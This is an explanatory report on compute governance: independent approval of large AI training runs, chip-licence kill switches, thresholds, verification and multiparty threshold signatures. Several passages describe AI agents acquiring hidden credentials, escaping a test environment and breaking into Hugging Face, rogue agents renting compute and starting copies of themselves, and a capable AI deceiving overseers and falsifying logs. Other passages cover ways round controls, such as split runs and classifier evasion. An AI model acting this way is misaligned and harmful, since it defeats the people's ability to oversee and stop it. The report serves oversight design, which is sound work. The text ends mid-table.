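# Independent human approval for scaling AI compute, and hardware kill switches for frontier AI

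## What compute control is and what the two tools are meant to do

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Compute control, which researchers usually call compute governance, uses developers' access to compute to influence what they build and run. Two of its tools feature in the debate over frontier AI, meaning models at or near the limit of current capability. Independent approval requires a developer to get permission from people who do not answer to it before a project can use more compute. A kill switch lets someone stop an AI system quickly, through its software, its chips or the data centre.

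### Chips, training and weights

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. During training, a computer feeds the model enormous amounts of text or other data, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the model after training, when the weights stay fixed. Both training and inference are nearly all arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly a single addition or multiplication, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s.

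AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 do huge numbers of these operations in parallel. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips. The chips must constantly exchange results, so developers usually put them in one data centre with fast cabling, heavy cooling and a large electricity supply. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) cite an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, large for its time, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding storage and cooling.

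Running a trained model, called inference, takes fewer chips than training it. A single copy needs perhaps a few dozen, according to the same source. Inference still uses most AI compute because popular models run as many copies at once. A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough suitable chips can run the model without its developer's consent, which matters for any plan to stop a model.

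### Why regulators look at compute

More compute has so far reliably produced better models. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Researchers have also fitted "scaling laws", curves that show a model's error falling smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. So a regulator who knows how much compute a project uses knows something, though far from everything, about how capable the result will be. Data, algorithms and skilled people matter too, but governments have trouble counting them or restricting access to them. Compute differs from them in four ways.

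Large amounts of compute are detectable. A facility that covers several football fields, costs up to several billion dollars and needs permits and a power allocation is hard to hide, though an operator could build it underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite pictures also do not show whether the chips in a building are training a model or doing something else.

Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, if necessary by unplugging it, and while one user occupies the chip nobody else can use the same capacity. Neither is true of a published algorithm. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

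Officials can also measure compute, because chips can be counted and have known speeds. This lets them write rules with numerical thresholds. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. If each of those 20,000 H100s sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible working rate, the cluster would take about 145 days to reach that threshold.

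Finally, very few companies make the hardware. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML was the only builder of the lithography machines TSMC depends on. The shares will have changed since, but this concentration is attractive to a regulator because a new requirement at a handful of firms would reach most new chips.

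Compute control becomes less effective over time. Each year, better algorithms reach a given ability with fewer operations and a dollar buys more operations, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites. Sastry and colleagues answer that the frontier keeps advancing too, so the most capable models of any year should still come from a few compute-rich projects. That is a reasonable answer for the newest models, but it doesn't address a dangerous ability that was expensive last year and is cheap now, or specialised systems such as the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2, which needed fewer than 10^23 operations.

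The case for controlling compute is weaker still for inference, which is the running of a trained model. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, that the sites able to run a system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites able to train it. A regulator can therefore use compute to control the training of a frontier model more effectively than to control a copy that is already outside its developer's control.

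### Permission before, shutdown after

The approval requirement applies before a workload grows. For example, a developer that has finished a trial run on 5,000 chips and wants 50,000 for the full run would submit its plans and the smaller model's test results to outside reviewers. The developer could not use the extra chips unless the reviewers agreed. Sastry and colleagues describe this as control over a metaphorical "start switch", which several parties could share. The reviewers have time but little direct evidence, since the full model does not exist yet. Wrongly refusing a run would cause delay and lost benefit, and it could take months for anyone to discover that a run should not have been approved.

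A kill switch, by contrast, is meant for when something has already gone wrong, the people in charge have evidence of it, and time is short. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the idea to the safety systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions turn hazardous. But Mark Nitzberg, who directs a Berkeley research centre on AI safety, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a factory has one big switch, while for AI the idea is still more an aspiration than a reality. In the same article, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, called a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible.

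Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, doubts shutdown is the right concern. Gates thinks AI systems do not yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and that policymakers should require monitoring instead. Vermeer partly agrees, since he thinks local measures could have handled the incidents so far. But Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators. These agents are still some way from being unstoppable, but their behavior is a reason to work out a stopping procedure before anyone needs it, since monitoring alone would not give operators a way to stop a system.

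The two tools complement each other, since reviewers will miss dangers that appear only in use, and a shutdown cannot recover weights that someone has already copied. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for slowing chips instead of shutting them down, because many threats do not require a complete halt and a full-chip kill switch would also disrupt unrelated work on the same system.

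### One licence for both jobs

A single mechanism can serve as both an approval requirement and a kill switch. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an operating licence, a signed digital permission with an expiry date, which a chip must hold before it will do certain work. If only very large training runs require the licence, it is a form of approval, since a run can start only after the developer passes an audit and the authority signs. The licence becomes a remote off-switch if it is required for any use of the chip, because the authority can then stop the chip by declining to renew.

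Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out how the exchange could work inside the chip:

1. A circuit on the chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, probably by way of the chip's owner.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid for that number only, so nobody can reuse an old one.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds a set amount to a stored allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
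4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the circuit halts the part of the chip that it controls.

A chip's owner controls what reaches it and could block a "stop" message. A dead-man's switch avoids this problem by making the chip stop unless it keeps receiving permission, so an owner who blocks messages makes it stop sooner.

The drawback is run-on time, the period for which hardware keeps working after the authority refuses permission. Suppose a licence covers 24 hours of work and the chip cannot store a second one. A refusal then takes up to 24 hours to take effect, and 12 on average if it comes at a random moment. Nitzberg imagines a message every minute. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so that a broken connection does not halt lawful work. A day's delay is tolerable for ending a suspicious training run that has months to go, but a shutdown that takes a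 day is close to useless against an agent that is already breaking into hospitals.

Combining the tools gives one authority the powers of both. If it licenses all use of a chip, it can end a customer's business by not issuing a licence, even if lawmakers created it only to vet the largest training runs. Petrie and colleagues suggest limiting this power by allowing a basic set of safe uses without a licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, describes enforcement inside the hardware as largely theoretical.

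### Where a stop can take hold

Chips are only one place to intervene. Feldgoise and colleagues distinguish "intervention levels", from the physical hardware up to the software and communications through which an AI system affects the world. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with the technical ability to carry out a stop, who may not be the ones who built or own the AI. At most levels, an intervention can be narrow or broad. The table applies this scheme to five levels, and the actors and weaknesses for most of them come from Colgan and colleagues.

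| Level | Who can act | Narrow stop | Broad stop | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User account | The service provider | End one session | Suspend a whole customer | The agent holds credentials that no person knows about |
| Model | The developer | Restrict some users' access | Withdraw the model | Copies run on computers outside the developer's control |
| Network | Cloud provider, internet carriers and exchanges | Block one address | Cut all of a site's connections | Someone misses one path |
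| Facility | Data centre operator; outside it, the electricity utility | Disconnect one machine | Cut power to the building | The operator refuses or is unreachable; backup power takes over from the grid |
| Chip | The licensing authority, if the chip needs a licence | Refuse one chip | Refuse every chip | The chip runs on until its allowance is spent |

Products already exist for the stops near the top of the table. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or in an emergency a company's entire account. Stops like these suit cases where a known customer is misusing a model. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader stops at once, and Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader stops cause more collateral damage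 and need more coordination.

A control meant for one level can easily affect another. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The order concerned user accounts, but Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

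### What any design must answer

Legislatures took up the subject in 2026 largely because of an incident in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that by late November Lieu was pressing for passage before the new Congress sits in January.

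Whatever happens to the bill, anyone designing either tool has to settle the same few questions, starting with what triggers it. For approval, the trigger might be a compute threshold. For a kill switch, it is usually an alarm, and alarms miss things. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks, it missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time.

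Either the developer or an outside authority could decide when to stop a system. The developer knows the system best but would lose money and fall behind competitors by stopping it, so Vermeer doubts that companies would use even an easy switch. An outside authority has less to lose from a shutdown but knows less about the system.

To stop the harm, someone has to find where it is coming from, choose the least disruptive action that would end it, reach the person able to carry out that action, and then check that it worked.

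How quickly an AI activity can be stopped depends on the method. At OpenAI, staff who receive an alarm must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A court order takes longer, and an expiring licence takes effect only when its remaining allowance runs out.

If a dead-man's switch loses its connection, it stops harmless work. A switch that needs an active command leaves a dangerous system running when the command does not arrive. Backups at other levels help only if they do not all fail together. Colgan and colleagues think they might, because a capable AI system could deceive the people who would order the shutdown, falsify the logs they rely on, and compromise the computers that would carry the order.

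## Deciding which workloads need approval

An approval rule needs a trigger that a developer can check before starting a job and an outsider can check afterwards. Most proposals use compute because a developer can estimate it from a plan, whereas nobody can yet reliably predict what an unbuilt model will be able to do.

### Estimating a training run

Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

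C ≈ 6ND

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights (usually called parameters) and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. The six is roughly the number of operations each parameter needs per token. Two are for multiplying the parameter by a number and adding the result to a running total, and about four more are for working out how to adjust the parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only the ones in use.

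A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, is roughly the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024. Training it takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, about 40% of its peak speed, the run takes 25 million chip-hours, or 65 days on 16,000 chips.

The developer chooses N and D in advance, so it can put the estimate in its request. An auditor can check the estimate by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and their working speed. The two figures should roughly agree.

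### Four possible triggers

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The 400-billion-parameter model's training compute is 3.6 times that threshold. Developers don't need permission to exceed it, but they must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will do so, and must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can also contest the presumption, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). An approval rule could use the same threshold but would have to make developers file before the training run.

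A fixed threshold is easy to plan around, but it counts all operations equally. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can double the count on the same hardware. A regulator could correct for this by giving each format its own weight.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill before the U.S. Congress, uses money instead. It covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power "at the prevailing market price of cloud computing in the United States", which the Secretary of Homeland Security would determine. (Crossing the line brings the bill's shutdown duty, not a need for approval.) To compare this with the EU's line, divide the budget by the hourly price of a chip, then multiply by 3,600 seconds and by the chip's working speed. The median on-demand price of an H100 was $3.38 an hour in August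 2026, so $100 million buys 29.6 million chip-hours, or about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Other prices give very different answers:

| Price per H100-hour | Chip-hours for $100 million | Compute for $100 million | Cost of the 400-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.49 (cheapest marketplaces) | 67.1 million | 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP | $37 million |
| $3.38 (median) | 29.6 million | 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP | $85 million |
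| $7.50 (roughly Amazon's price) | 13.3 million | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | $188 million |

So the bill would cover the example model at Amazon's price but not at the median price. It is unclear whether "prevailing" means a median, a list price or the discounted rate on a long contract, and whether "developed" includes failed experiments, which could add a lot to the total. The Secretary could clarify both terms when updating the bill's definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

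A regulator could also look at the size of the cluster. The revoked 2023 US order required reports on clusters that had fast enough networking and exceeded 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. Aguirre (2025), in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, proposes stricter verification from 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s. Inspectors can check a cluster before any job runs on it, but its size doesn't determine how long a job will run or what the job is for. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster at Aguirre's threshold would need about 290 days to reach the EU threshold, and one at the US threshold would need about three days.

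Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about. Aguirre would sort systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence, and require advance approval of a safety plan for any system strong in all three. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that scaling laws do not yet reliably predict a model's practical abilities. Reviewers can instead test a smaller predecessor, or the model itself partway through training.

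Shavit also describes rules that combine the two measures. For example, once a model has had more than a set amount of training in writing code, its developer might have to stop if the model scores above a certain level on a set of tests. Combining the measures seems better than using either alone, because the developer can tell early from compute whether it has to apply, and the test results give reviewers something more relevant to judge.

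### Growth without a new training run

"Scaling" usually means a bigger training run, but a developer can get much more out of a model it already has.

One way is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the weights to favour attempts that score well. Generating an attempt takes about 2N operations per token, and training on it takes another 6N. If the 400-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts and is trained on all of them, that adds 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 44% of the original run. A permit for the original run should therefore state how much reinforcement learning it includes. Otherwise the developer could use much more compute than reviewers considered.

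Many models also do better when they use more inference compute to work on a problem for longer. This changes no weights, so a training threshold doesn't count it. Aguirre proposes a separate cap on inference of 10^20 FLOP/s. For the example model, which needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, that would allow up to 125 million tokens a second, enough for 2.5 million copies writing 50 tokens a second each. Real chips would run fewer copies, but the cap would still affect only enormous deployments.

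FLOP/s is also a poor measure of inference, which depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. According to a November 2026 analysis in *Our latest work*, a list of studies by the research group Epoch AI, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. On those figures, the same FLOP/s would support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

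A company might also go from running 1,000 copies of an agent to 100,000. Ordinary businesses do this whenever they gain customers, so requiring approval every time would overwhelm the reviewers. A narrower rule could cover only large groups of agents working on a sensitive task, such as building the next model, but then someone would have to verify what the agents are working on as well as how many chips they use.

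The hardest case is an agent that starts its own jobs. With cloud credentials, it can rent chips, launch a training run or start more copies of itself without a person filing a request. The approval rule would then have to apply to the computing resources used. Any job an agent launches could count towards the limit of the workload that launched it, and the cloud provider could refuse anything beyond the approved total. Aguirre's plan has a similar feature for large clusters, which would need regular permission from a remote "governor" that also handles requests for more computation.

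This extra inference would not bring a system under the AI Kill Switch Act as written, because the bill's $100 million threshold applies to development. The Secretary would have to consider how developers deploy their systems when updating the definitions, so a later rule could include inference.

### Checking the numbers

Regulators have so far mostly relied on developers to report their training compute accurately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has set up an independent technical way to verify those reports. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines give companies a reason to report honestly but do not help officials detect misreporting.

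Cloud bills are the most obvious second source. A provider knows which chips a customer rented and for how long, and in *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) consider these records very hard or impossible for customers to alter. From them the provider can calculate a "compute budget", the most computation the customer could have used. A budget of 5 × 10^25 FLOP might have gone into one large training run, ten smaller ones or a popular chatbot, so the bill can rule out a training run large enough to need approval but can't prove that one took place. Cloud bills also don't cover developers that use their own data centres.

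Providers can check who their customers are. Names, addresses and payment details are easy to fake, so Heim and colleagues suggest using banks' "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns the customer. This is practical because few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model. Providers could also keep a running total of chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

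A provider can use a workload classifier, a program that infers the type of job from signals such as power draw, memory use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster, that distinguished AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That is encouraging, but the test was easier than the real task would be. Researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the classifier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that nobody has systematically tested accuracy under deliberate evasion. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists resistance to evasion, such as adding noise or splitting workloads, as an unsolved problem.

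Even if no one cheats, a 5% error rate is high. Suppose that 10 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are frontier training runs and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. It would flag about 500 other jobs along with nine or ten of the frontier runs, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct. The provider can avoid most of these false alarms by first excluding every job that uses too few chips for a frontier run. If 20 jobs remain, it can expect about one error and can ask that customer to explain.

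Power meters give a rougher signal. They can detect a large, steady load, but a climate simulation may produce one too. No published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

The chips themselves could measure their workloads. H100s already have counters that track operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, so a determined owner might falsify the readings. Tamper-resistant counters still need research and development.

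Shavit's proposal would let inspectors check what a chip was doing months earlier. It has three parts:

1. Each chip's firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, or a short digital fingerprint of them.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors and developer then verify together that training according to the transcript would really have produced the snapshots.
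3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If an illegal run used 1% of a company's chips and every chip in the run kept a snapshot, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). If the run used 10% of the chips, a sample of 29 would be enough. The developer would not have to reveal its data or its model. But the scheme detects violations after the fact, so it would support an approval rule by deterring unapproved runs, not by physically preventing them. Shavit presents it as a high-level design with open problems, and hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023 may lack the security features it needs.

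### Split runs and distilled models

A developer could try to avoid review by dividing the work. It might train a model to 9 × 10^24 FLOP with one cloud provider, then copy the weights to another and continue, so that neither provider records a run above 10^25 FLOP. Heim and colleagues compare this with "structuring", which means breaking up a bank transfer to stay below the reporting limit.

One reply is to watch the rate of compute use as well as the total. A customer who uses 20,000 H100s for ten days consumes only 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but would pass 10^25 in another four and a half days at the same rate, so the provider has reason to ask where the model will be moved next. Providers would also have to share their records with each other or with a regulator. Sharing records raises privacy problems and doesn't work if the second provider is in a country that won't cooperate.

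Cumulative counting deals with the legal side of the problem. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) require developers to count all compute that contributed to a model's abilities, including the compute used to train any earlier weights they built on. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. Safety testing does not count, nor does compute that only added to the staff's knowledge. Moving the weights to another provider does not reset the total, but someone still has to detect the move.

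Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, shows how much depends on the counting rule. Suppose a developer uses the 400-billion-parameter model to write 2 trillion tokens and trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them:

- The small model's own training takes 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a hundredth of the EU threshold.
- Adding the compute that generated the data brings the total to 1.7 × 10^24, still well below.
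- Adding the large model's training as well gives 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold.

Aguirre would count every computation that could have affected the result, tracing back to the point where a person had significantly changed the input. The Commission's guidelines also count computation beyond the small model's own, but they exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. This exception is sensible for honest developers, but others could avoid counting that compute by publishing their synthetic data first.

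The objection to full cumulative counting is that it covers too much. A company that distils a frontier model into a spam filter would need the same approval as the frontier developer, and if someone else owns the frontier model, the company may not know how much compute to report. The best answer is probably to use the cumulative total to decide whether to test the small model, and to exempt the model if the tests show it is harmless. Testing a model this small would cost little compared with a frontier review.

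### Falling costs

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye for Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In one case, the price of answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 in under 18 months. Other estimates are lower, such as the five- to tenfold a year in *The Price of Progress* (2025).

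These figures are for running models, and they do not mean that training gets 13 times cheaper each year. Part of the fall in prices may come from competition, as companies can no longer charge a premium for a new capability. If the trend holds, the money that runs 1,000 copies of an agent this year will run 13,000 equally capable ones next year, and any trigger based on inference spending would quickly become less effective.

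The effect on training thresholds depends on how fast developers learn to reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If that requirement fell threefold a year, it would drop below the EU's threshold in just over two years. If it fell 13-fold a year, which is best treated as a pessimistic case, it would do so in 11 months.

Another problem with a dollar threshold is that better chips change how much compute the money buys. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of newly purchased AI chips grows by about 49% a year. If compute per rental dollar grew at the same rate, $100 million would buy 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP after three years instead of 4.3 × 10^25. But rental prices can also rise. The median price of renting an H100 for an hour rose from $3.00 to $3.38 in the year to August 2026, so the bill's threshold became slightly stricter for that chip.

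The usual reply is to update the threshold, but people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and France and Germany want it raised to ease the burden on local firms. One proposal would raise it to 10^26. Aguirre, by contrast, wants an international agency that could lower the limit when algorithms improve.

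Both sides have a point because they address different problems. A higher threshold keeps reviewers focused on the frontier, while a lower one still covers last year's dangerous abilities but requires reviewing many more harmless projects. A legislature could raise the threshold on a published schedule and let an expert board lower it quickly after a breakthrough in efficiency. It could also require capability tests for smaller models before release.

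Lowering the approval threshold works only up to a point. Shavit's system would not cover training on small numbers of consumer chips, and Shavit argues that enforcing rules at that scale would mean policing people's personal computers, which would be ethically unacceptable.

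## How several parties jointly approve a run

When a planned workload crosses the trigger, someone has to approve or reject the developer's request. If a single official could do that, one mistake or bribe would be enough to allow a dangerous run. Approval schemes therefore divide the decision among several parties, and in the more ambitious versions the chips will not start until enough of those parties have signed.

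### One request, from filing to release

Nobody has built the whole procedure, but the published designs fit together roughly as follows. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. That takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP by the 6ND formula (6 × parameters × tokens). The developer adds compute for reinforcement learning and failed attempts, and asks for 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP on 50,000 H100s. The run would take about 87 days at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip.

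1. The developer files a plan. It gives the model's size, the data, the chips and their location, the planned reinforcement learning, and the test results of a smaller predecessor. Software reduces the file to a short digital fingerprint, which changes completely if anyone alters so much as a comma.
2. The reviewers, perhaps a regulator, an auditor and an international body, examine the plan separately. They ask questions and may test the smaller model themselves.
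3. Each reviewer signs or refuses. The text they sign contains the plan's fingerprint, the identities of the chips, the limit of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and an expiry date.
4. Once there are enough signatures, software combines them.
5. The chips check the result and work until the allowance runs out, after which the developer has to file again.

The reviewers can release the compute in instalments. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre's remote "governor" would license a set amount of compute at a time, and several governors could share control by requiring signatures from N of M of them for each licence. In the example, five instalments of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would last about 17 days each, and the reviewers could test the partly trained model before signing for the next one.

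The signatures prove that the reviewers agreed to a particular text, but not that the developer is following it. A chip can count operations but can't check whether the training data matches the description in the plan, so someone still has to inspect the run afterwards, perhaps with the snapshots and transcripts that Shavit proposed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats enforcement and verification as separate jobs for this reason, and warns that enforcement alone invites covert circumvention.

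Sastry and colleagues point out that anyone voting on a run must know its relevant features, some of which are commercially sensitive. They suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might use one to show that its plan stays under 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP without disclosing the model's design. It could not prove that the model will be safe in the same way, because a proof needs a mathematically precise statement and nobody has one for safety.

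### How several signatures become one

A digital signature shows who wrote a message. Bunz (2017), in *State of cryptography*, introduces the idea with a payment: Alice hears that Bob is sending her a coin, and needs to know that the message really came from Bob. It works in three steps:

1. Bob's computer generates two linked numbers. The private key stays secret, and the public key can go to anyone, including the maker of a chip.
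2. To sign, the computer combines the private key with the message's fingerprint. The result is the signature.
3. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. If either has changed by a single digit, the check fails. Working out the private key from the public one would take impossibly long.

The simplest way to require k signatures out of n is to store all n public keys on the chip and have it count the valid signatures. Everyone can see who signed, but replacing a reviewer means updating the list on every chip.

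A threshold signature uses a single key split into shares. Suppose the private key is the number 7 and any two of three reviewers should be able to sign. Each reviewer gets one point on a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7. If the line is y = 7 + 4x, the points could be 11 (at x = 1), 15 (at x = 2) and 19 (at x = 3). One point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Two points determine the line and therefore the key. If the rule requires three signatures, a parabola replaces the line.

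Putting two points together would expose the key to whoever did the calculation, and that person could then sign alone. Threshold signatures avoid this. Suppose the fingerprint is 5 and signing means multiplying it by the key, so that the correct signature is 35. The first reviewer multiplies 11 by 5 and sends 55. The second multiplies 15 by 5 and sends 75. On any straight line, the value at 0 is twice the value at 1 minus the value at 2, so anyone can now calculate 2 × 55 − 75 = 35. That is the right signature, and nobody had to reconstruct the key. (With numbers this small, anyone could divide 35 by 5 and find it. Real schemes use a kind of arithmetic in which the multiplication is easy and the division is practically impossible.)

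According to the slides for Bunz's talk at the Scaling Bitcoin workshop (2017), the result looks like an ordinary signature and stays the same length however many signers there are, even with thousands of keys. A chip would need to store only one public key. *Possible futures of the Ethereum protocol, part 6* (2024) describes splitting a key across several devices as a 40-year-old technique. The speculative part is building a chip whose owner can't bypass the signature check.

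The reviewers have to generate their shares of the key jointly, since anyone who made the whole key and handed out pieces could keep a copy. The finished signature also hides who took part. The slides list this as a privacy benefit, but after an accident investigators would want to know which reviewers had approved the run. Reviewers could solve this by each publishing a separate signed decision with reasons.

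### Votes, vetoes and nuclear locks

Sastry and colleagues call this arrangement multiparty control. The parties would cast digital "votes" and "vetoes" to decide who may use large amounts of compute, both for training runs and for the riskiest inference jobs. In the version Sastry and colleagues describe, chips would start a workload only after all the parties had signed it, so each party would have a veto. They call the proposal speculative and say it may be justified only in extreme scenarios.

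Their precedent is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock in or attached to a nuclear weapon. The weapon will not arm until someone enters the right code. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) lists PALs among the measures that allow authorised use and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use.

A PAL is a lock that only checks a code. Sastry and colleagues describe PALs as requiring several authorised people, but that requirement comes mainly from how the military holds the codes and from the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a weapon or carry out a critical step alone. In a Minuteman missile crew, both officers compare the code in a launch order with a sealed copy, which is kept in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of the locks. They then turn their launch keys at the same time. On the older Titan II missile, the switches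 were too far apart for one person to reach both, according to a passage quoted by Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*.

The comparison with nuclear launches is weakest on judgement, because launch officers check that an order is genuine but don't assess whether launching is a good idea. James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) separates the authority to order a launch from the ability to carry one out. The two-person rule divides the ability, while several nuclear states give the legal authority to one leader. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* finds authority concentrated in this way in practically every nuclear-armed state. An exact copy of the nuclear system would have one official approve every training run and two technicians start it together, without the shared judgement that approval schemes are meant to provide.

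The circumstances also differ, because a PAL blocks something its owner hopes never to do, whereas reviewers would approve most requests. The government that owns a warhead wants the lock to work, but a developer with thousands of chips in its own building may not. AI approval does have one advantage, which is that a training run takes months and reviewers can refuse the next instalment, while nobody can recall a missile after launch.

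Sastry and colleagues also see a political problem with multiparty control. It spreads power, because no developer can take a huge risk alone, but it also gives each veto holder enormous power. They warn that well-meant veto rights in other fields have blocked desirable projects, including some that would have served the purpose the vetoes were created for. If approval must be unanimous, a party could also withhold its signature to extract an unrelated concession. Requiring only some of the signatures makes this harder, because the developer can go to the other parties.

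### How many signatures to require

Requiring more signatures makes it harder to approve a dangerous run but easier to block a harmless one, and this trade-off can be calculated. Nuclear planners face a similar problem, which the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the "always/never" dilemma: weapons should always work when properly ordered and never otherwise.

Let n be the number of reviewers and k the number of signatures needed. Let a be the chance that a reviewer signs a bad run, and b the chance that a reviewer refuses a good one. If reviewers make their mistakes independently:

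P(bad run approved) = Σ C(n, i) × a^i × (1 − a)^(n − i), for i from k to n

P(good run blocked) = Σ C(n, i) × b^i × (1 − b)^(n − i), for i from n − k + 1 to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i reviewers out of n. The second sum starts at n − k + 1 because that many refusals leave fewer than k signatures.

Suppose three reviewers are each independently wrong 10% of the time, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. If all three must sign, they approve a bad run only when all three are wrong, which happens 0.1% of the time (0.1^3). But they also block 27.1% of good runs (1 − 0.9^3), because one wrong decision is enough to block a run. If only two signatures are required, they approve 2.8% of bad runs and block 2.8% of good ones (3 × 0.1^2 × 0.9 + 0.1^3).

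| Signatures needed | Bad runs approved | Good runs blocked | Bad runs approved if 5% fool everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
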